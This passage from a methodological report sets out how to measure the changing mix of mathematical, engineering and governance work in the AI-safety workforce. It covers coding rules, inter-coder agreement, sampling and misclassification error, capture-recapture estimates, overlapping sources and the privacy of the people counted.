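The team should first write down who belongs to the workforce. 80,000 Hours did this in December 2022, when it estimated that about 400 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI. It left out people still training for such work, and engineers building AI systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use those systems. It put the number in supporting roles at about 800, with a 90% range from 2 to 2,357. The team could publish every share with and without supporting roles, and with and without the staff who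 train commercial language models.

Staff counts need a fixed date, such as 1 December, while counts of advertisements, admissions and grants need to cover a full year. The early years have so few records that the team would have to pool several years. The table marks where numbers exist, where only documents survive and where there is nothing.

| Source | 2014–2018 | 2019–2022 | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
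| Headcounts by research agenda | Documents, plus later estimates projected backwards | Numbers for 2022 | Numbers for 2025 |
| Job advertisements | Documents | Documents | Numbers from March 2023 |
| Employer surveys and interviews | Numbers from 2016, mostly from leaders outside AI | Numbers for 2019 only | Mostly rankings and impressions |
| Training admissions | Documents | Documents and a few numbers | Numbers |
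| Forum posts and papers | Numbers | Numbers | Numbers |
| Grants | Numbers | Numbers | Numbers |
| Jobs filled without an advertisement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Only papers and grants have numbers for the whole period, and they are very indirect measures of what employers ask for. Job advertisements measure this much more directly, but nobody has counted the ones from before 2023, so coding those would probably be the best use of the team's time. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) quotes totals of about 30 researchers in 2017 and 50 in 2020, but doesn't break them down by agenda. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists a reliable headcount for 2026 among the information that someone ought to publish.

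### One codebook for every source

A codebook is a set of written rules for assigning records to categories. Four categories are enough to test the popular claim.

- Mathematics and philosophy covers proofs, formal models and conceptual arguments that do not depend on experiments with trained models.
- Machine-learning engineering covers training, modifying and testing models, and building the software to do so.
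- Governance covers policy, law, strategy and political work.
- Other covers everything else, including security, management, operations and communications.

Coders should classify each person by the work they will do and ignore job titles and degrees. A philosopher hired to draft regulations belongs under governance. If a job clearly combines two kinds of work, it counts as half in each category. Coders also need an "unclear" label so that they don't have to guess. The team can then calculate each category's share twice, once counting all the unclear records in that category and once counting none of them.

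Next, the team maps each source's own categories onto the codebook.

| Original category | Codebook category |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations, in McAleese's 2025 headcount | Mathematics and philosophy |
| Interpretability, in the same headcount | Decide group by group |
| "Policy" tag on the 80,000 Hours job board | Governance |
| "Information security" tag on the job board | Other |
| "Research" tag on the job board | None, so read the advertisement |
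| "Math and AI researchers", in the 2016 employer survey | None, and nobody can now separate the answers |

Some categories are hard to map even when the original source describes them well. Arb Research's 2025 taxonomy has an entry for developmental interpretability, the study of how structures form inside a model as it trains. Its 14 outputs include a mathematics paper, "Programs as Singularities", and an experimental study of how language models pick up linguistic knowledge during training. As with pragmatic interpretability, the reviewers' label for the general approach is not enough to determine how to map the category.

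They estimate that 10–50 full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on developmental interpretability. Their theory entries other than agent foundations total 14–73 FTEs, and counting all of developmental interpretability as mathematics would raise that range to 24–123. Counting it all as engineering would leave people whose main tool is algebraic geometry out of the mathematics total. The team would therefore have to classify the researchers one at a time.

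Arb Research's taxonomy would also be a poor codebook for other years. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers divided about 70 agendas among themselves, and split and merged many of them as they worked. They describe the result as specific to 2025. They asked 50 researchers to check the draft, but the page doesn't include a figure for how often two reviewers would have put the same paper in the same category.

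### Two coders

To get such a figure, two people code the same records without seeing each other's answers. They might practise on 50 records, rewrite any rules they interpreted differently, and then code a fresh sample of 200.

The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose each coder labels 10 of the 200 records as mathematics, but they choose the same record only 4 times. They still agree on 188 records, or 94%, because they both left out the other 184. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

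κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders each apply a label to a random 5% of records, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.05² + 0.95²). With observed agreement of 94%, kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The team should report kappa for each category and period, since coders may find old advertisements harder to classify than new ones.

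A language model could do the first pass, but it should be tested the same way. Żurek tried using Claude to sort employers by type for *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, but gave up because it labelled many private companies as NGOs.

### Sampling error

Suppose the team codes 200 vacancies from each of two periods, and the share for mathematics and philosophy falls from 30% to 20%. Even with perfect coding, part of that fall could be chance. For shares p₁ and p₂ and n vacancies in each period, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

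1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n] = 1.96 × √[(0.21 + 0.16) ÷ 200] ≈ 0.084

The fall is 10 points, with a margin of about 8 either way, so the true fall could be from about 2 to 18 points. With only 50 vacancies in each period, the margin would be 17 points, and the same result would be compatible with a rise.

The formula assumes that vacancies are independent, but those from the same employer tend to be alike. If each employer has m vacancies with a correlation of r between them, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. If each period's 200 vacancies came from 20 employers, ten each, and r were 0.2, the variance would be 2.8 times as large and the margin about 14 points. The team could then no longer rule out that nothing had changed. Adding employers therefore narrows the margin much more than adding vacancies from the same employers.

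### Coding error

A larger sample does not help if the coders are consistently wrong. Two rates describe their mistakes. Sensitivity, α, is the fraction of true cases that they catch, and specificity, β, is the fraction of other records that they correctly exclude. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how epidemiologists use these rates to correct an observed share:

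corrected share = (observed share + β − 1) ÷ (α + β − 1)

If coders catch 80% of the mathematical jobs and correctly exclude 90% of the others, an observed share of 20% implies a true share of 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 vacancies, 143 would be mathematical. The coders would catch 114 of those and wrongly add 86 of the other 857, for a total of 200 vacancies coded as mathematical.

The same correction turns an observed 30% into 29%, so the fall the coders reported, from 30% to 20%, becomes a larger one, from 29% to 14%. But the margin of error also grows, from about 8 points to 12, even if the team knows both error rates exactly.

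Coding errors distort the estimates for rare categories most. If 3% of vacancies were mathematical, the same coders would report 12%, and four-fifths of the jobs they labelled as mathematical would be mistakes. If they reported less than 10%, the formula would give a negative share, a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit the data. Since theory may be only a few per cent of technical research today, the team needs coders who almost never label an engineering job as mathematics.

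To measure α and β, the team has to determine the correct classification of each record in a validation sample that includes many records both inside and outside the category. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, correcting the results of a rapid HIV test lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%. The standard error of the corrected estimate was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the validation data included only 32 people without HIV.

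The error rates also need to be measured separately for each period. Suppose 20% of jobs are mathematical in both periods. Coders with the rates above would report 24% for the early period. If recent advertisements mention theory only in passing, the coders might catch 60% of the mathematical jobs in the later period and correctly exclude 98% of the rest. They would then report 14%. The reported share would fall by 10 points even though the true share had not changed.

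### Following the same employers

With corrected shares for each employer, the team can use Berman, Bound and Machin's formula to separate the effect of changes in the mix of employers from changes within each employer. The team should list every employer from the early period, including those that later closed, and look for records from each one in every later period. Leaving out the Future of Humanity Institute because it no longer exists would remove one of the main early employers.

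This comparison can cover only a small part of today's workforce. In McAleese's table, the employers that existed by 2014 and were still active in 2025 account for 36 of the 604 technical FTEs, or 6%. Moving the cut-off to 2018 raises that to 114, or 19%. The other four-fifths work for employers that opened later, so the team should report arrivals and closures separately.

### People missing from every list

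All these shares could be wrong if the staff lists miss some kinds of people more than others. 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote that roughly half the people hired in its recruitment searches had never been in its candidate database. This shows that a well-connected organisation can overlook many suitable people, but it doesn't mean the workforce is twice as large as the database, since the searches cover particular roles.

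Capture–recapture, a method for counting animals, estimates the number of unseen people from the overlap between two lists. Suppose one list has 600 names, another has 400, and 200 names are on both. The longer list includes half the people on the shorter one, so it presumably includes half of everyone:

N = (600 × 400) ÷ 200 = 1,200

The lists contain 800 different people between them, so about 400 are on neither.

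The method works only if being on one list does not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose the second compiler, after finding those 400 people independently, copies another 100 names from the first list. The second list now has 500 names and the overlap is 300, so the estimate drops to 1,000 and the lists look more complete than they are.

Two lists can be dependent even if neither was copied from the other. HRDAG (2015), a group that analyses data on human rights abuses, warns that lists of homicides favour well-known victims and killings with witnesses. Researchers with public profiles are similarly more likely to be listed. If 400 prominent researchers each had an 80% chance of being on each list, and 800 obscure ones each had a 10% chance, both lists would have about 400 names and would share about 264. That overlap implies a workforce of about 606, about half the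 true 1,200. Dependence can also make the estimate too high. A list of company staff and a list of independent forum authors would share few names however small the field was.

Imperfect matching has a similar effect. *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches* (Seber, Huakau and Simmons, 2000) compares a wrongly recorded name to an animal that has lost its tag. AI safety has an unusual version of this problem because many researchers publish under forum usernames. If the team failed to recognise 40 of the 200 shared names, its estimate would rise from 1,200 to 1,500.

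With a third list, the team could model some of the dependence. But Wesson et al. (2022), in *Evaluating tools for capture-recapture model selection*, caution that choosing the wrong model can produce an implausible total. To measure composition, the team would also need a separate estimate for each category, and these estimates are very unstable for small groups. If two lists had 8 and 6 theorists, an overlap of 4 would imply 12 in total, while an overlap of 2 would imply 24.

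### When sources agree because they share data

80,000 Hours combined three estimates to reach its figure of 400. The estimates were based on AI Watch, a count by Gavin Leech, and McAleese's 2022 count. 80,000 Hours adjusted them to a similar definition and took their geometric mean (the cube root of their product).

| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs | Governance share |
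|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 151 | 44% |
| Leech | 580 | 100 | 15% |
| McAleese | 267 | 81 | 23% |

The AI Watch and McAleese totals are almost identical, at 347 and 348, but one has nearly twice the governance share of the other. Similar totals are therefore not evidence that two sources agree on the field's composition.

Even the agreement about size is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates weren't independent and much of their information came from one database, AI Watch. McAleese had found his 2022 total similar to earlier ones, including an estimate of 300 by 80,000 Hours that relied on AI Watch. 80,000 Hours then used both AI Watch and McAleese in its new estimate. A reader of McAleese's 2022 post also noticed that a popular introduction to effective altruism gave the figure as 300 and cited AI Watch among its sources.

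The more recent sources have similar ties. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave McAleese data on organisations for the 2025 headcount, and MATS also ran the employer interviews and published the admissions figures. Barnes, who surveyed hiring managers, also manages the job board and supplied Żurek's data. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek acknowledges that her review of the evidence relies heavily on MATS and Kidd. She also thinks Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety. Coefficient Giving also funded Arb Research's review.

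A shared compiler can spread the same mistake to several sources, whereas a shared funder can cause a real change that appears in all of them. If Coefficient Giving paid for more experiments, the number of experimental grants, vacancies, fellowships and papers could all rise. The new jobs would exist, but the four increases would reflect one funder's decision, not many employers independently coming to want engineers. Shared categories can also hide the same people in every source. If every source files interpretability under engineering, none will count the mathematicians in that field as mathematicians.

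A simple formula gives a sense of the cost. If *k* equally precise sources have errors with an average correlation of r, together they are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent sources. Six sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.7. Nobody has measured the correlation between these sources, so 0.5 is just an illustration. In practice, the team should record who compiled each source, who paid for it and which earlier lists it used. It could then repeat the analysis without anything connected to MATS, and again without anything from 80,000 Hours, to see whether the trend survives.

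### Rebuilding careers from public records

Career histories could be a more independent check if the team collected them from archived staff pages, CVs and LinkedIn profiles rather than from existing lists. They are also the only realistic way to fill the bottom row of the coverage table. If someone started a job that no surviving advertisement describes, they may well have found it through personal contacts.

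AI Watch is the obvious starting point, but many of its positions lack dates. A quick way to find missing end dates is to look for people with two jobs that both lack one, since one of those jobs has probably ended. Interns are mostly missing, because organisations rarely list them on team pages. If theory institutes tend to take people on as full researchers while engineering teams start them as interns, the records would overstate theory's share of newcomers. Finding out what each person did would require asking former staff or reading what they wrote at the time.

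Collecting all this reduces the privacy of the people involved. Even if each fact is already public, a complete dated career reveals more than a name on an old web page. Connecting forum usernames to real names would help to match the lists, but could expose people who chose a pseudonym for good reason. AI Watch's informal policy is to remove information on request only if the person has a reasonable justification and the information is hard to find elsewhere, and its maintainers may refuse even then.

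Their example of a good reason for removal is someone moving into mental health work who does not want clients to look them up. Such removals could bias the historical record, because people who have left the field have more reason to request them. If many of them were early theorists, deleting their entries would make the 2014 workforce look less theoretical than it was. The team could avoid this by deleting only the name and keeping the year and the category of work.

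Publishing only totals would protect most people, but not those in the smallest groups. MIRI had three researchers when Soares wrote his guide, so a table of its staff by skill would describe identifiable individuals. Statistical offices often hide cells that small, but doing so here would remove much of the evidence about 2014. There were probably only a few dozen safety researchers at the time, so it would be better for the team to write to each of them and ask for permission to publish, their dates of employment and a description of the work they were hired to do.
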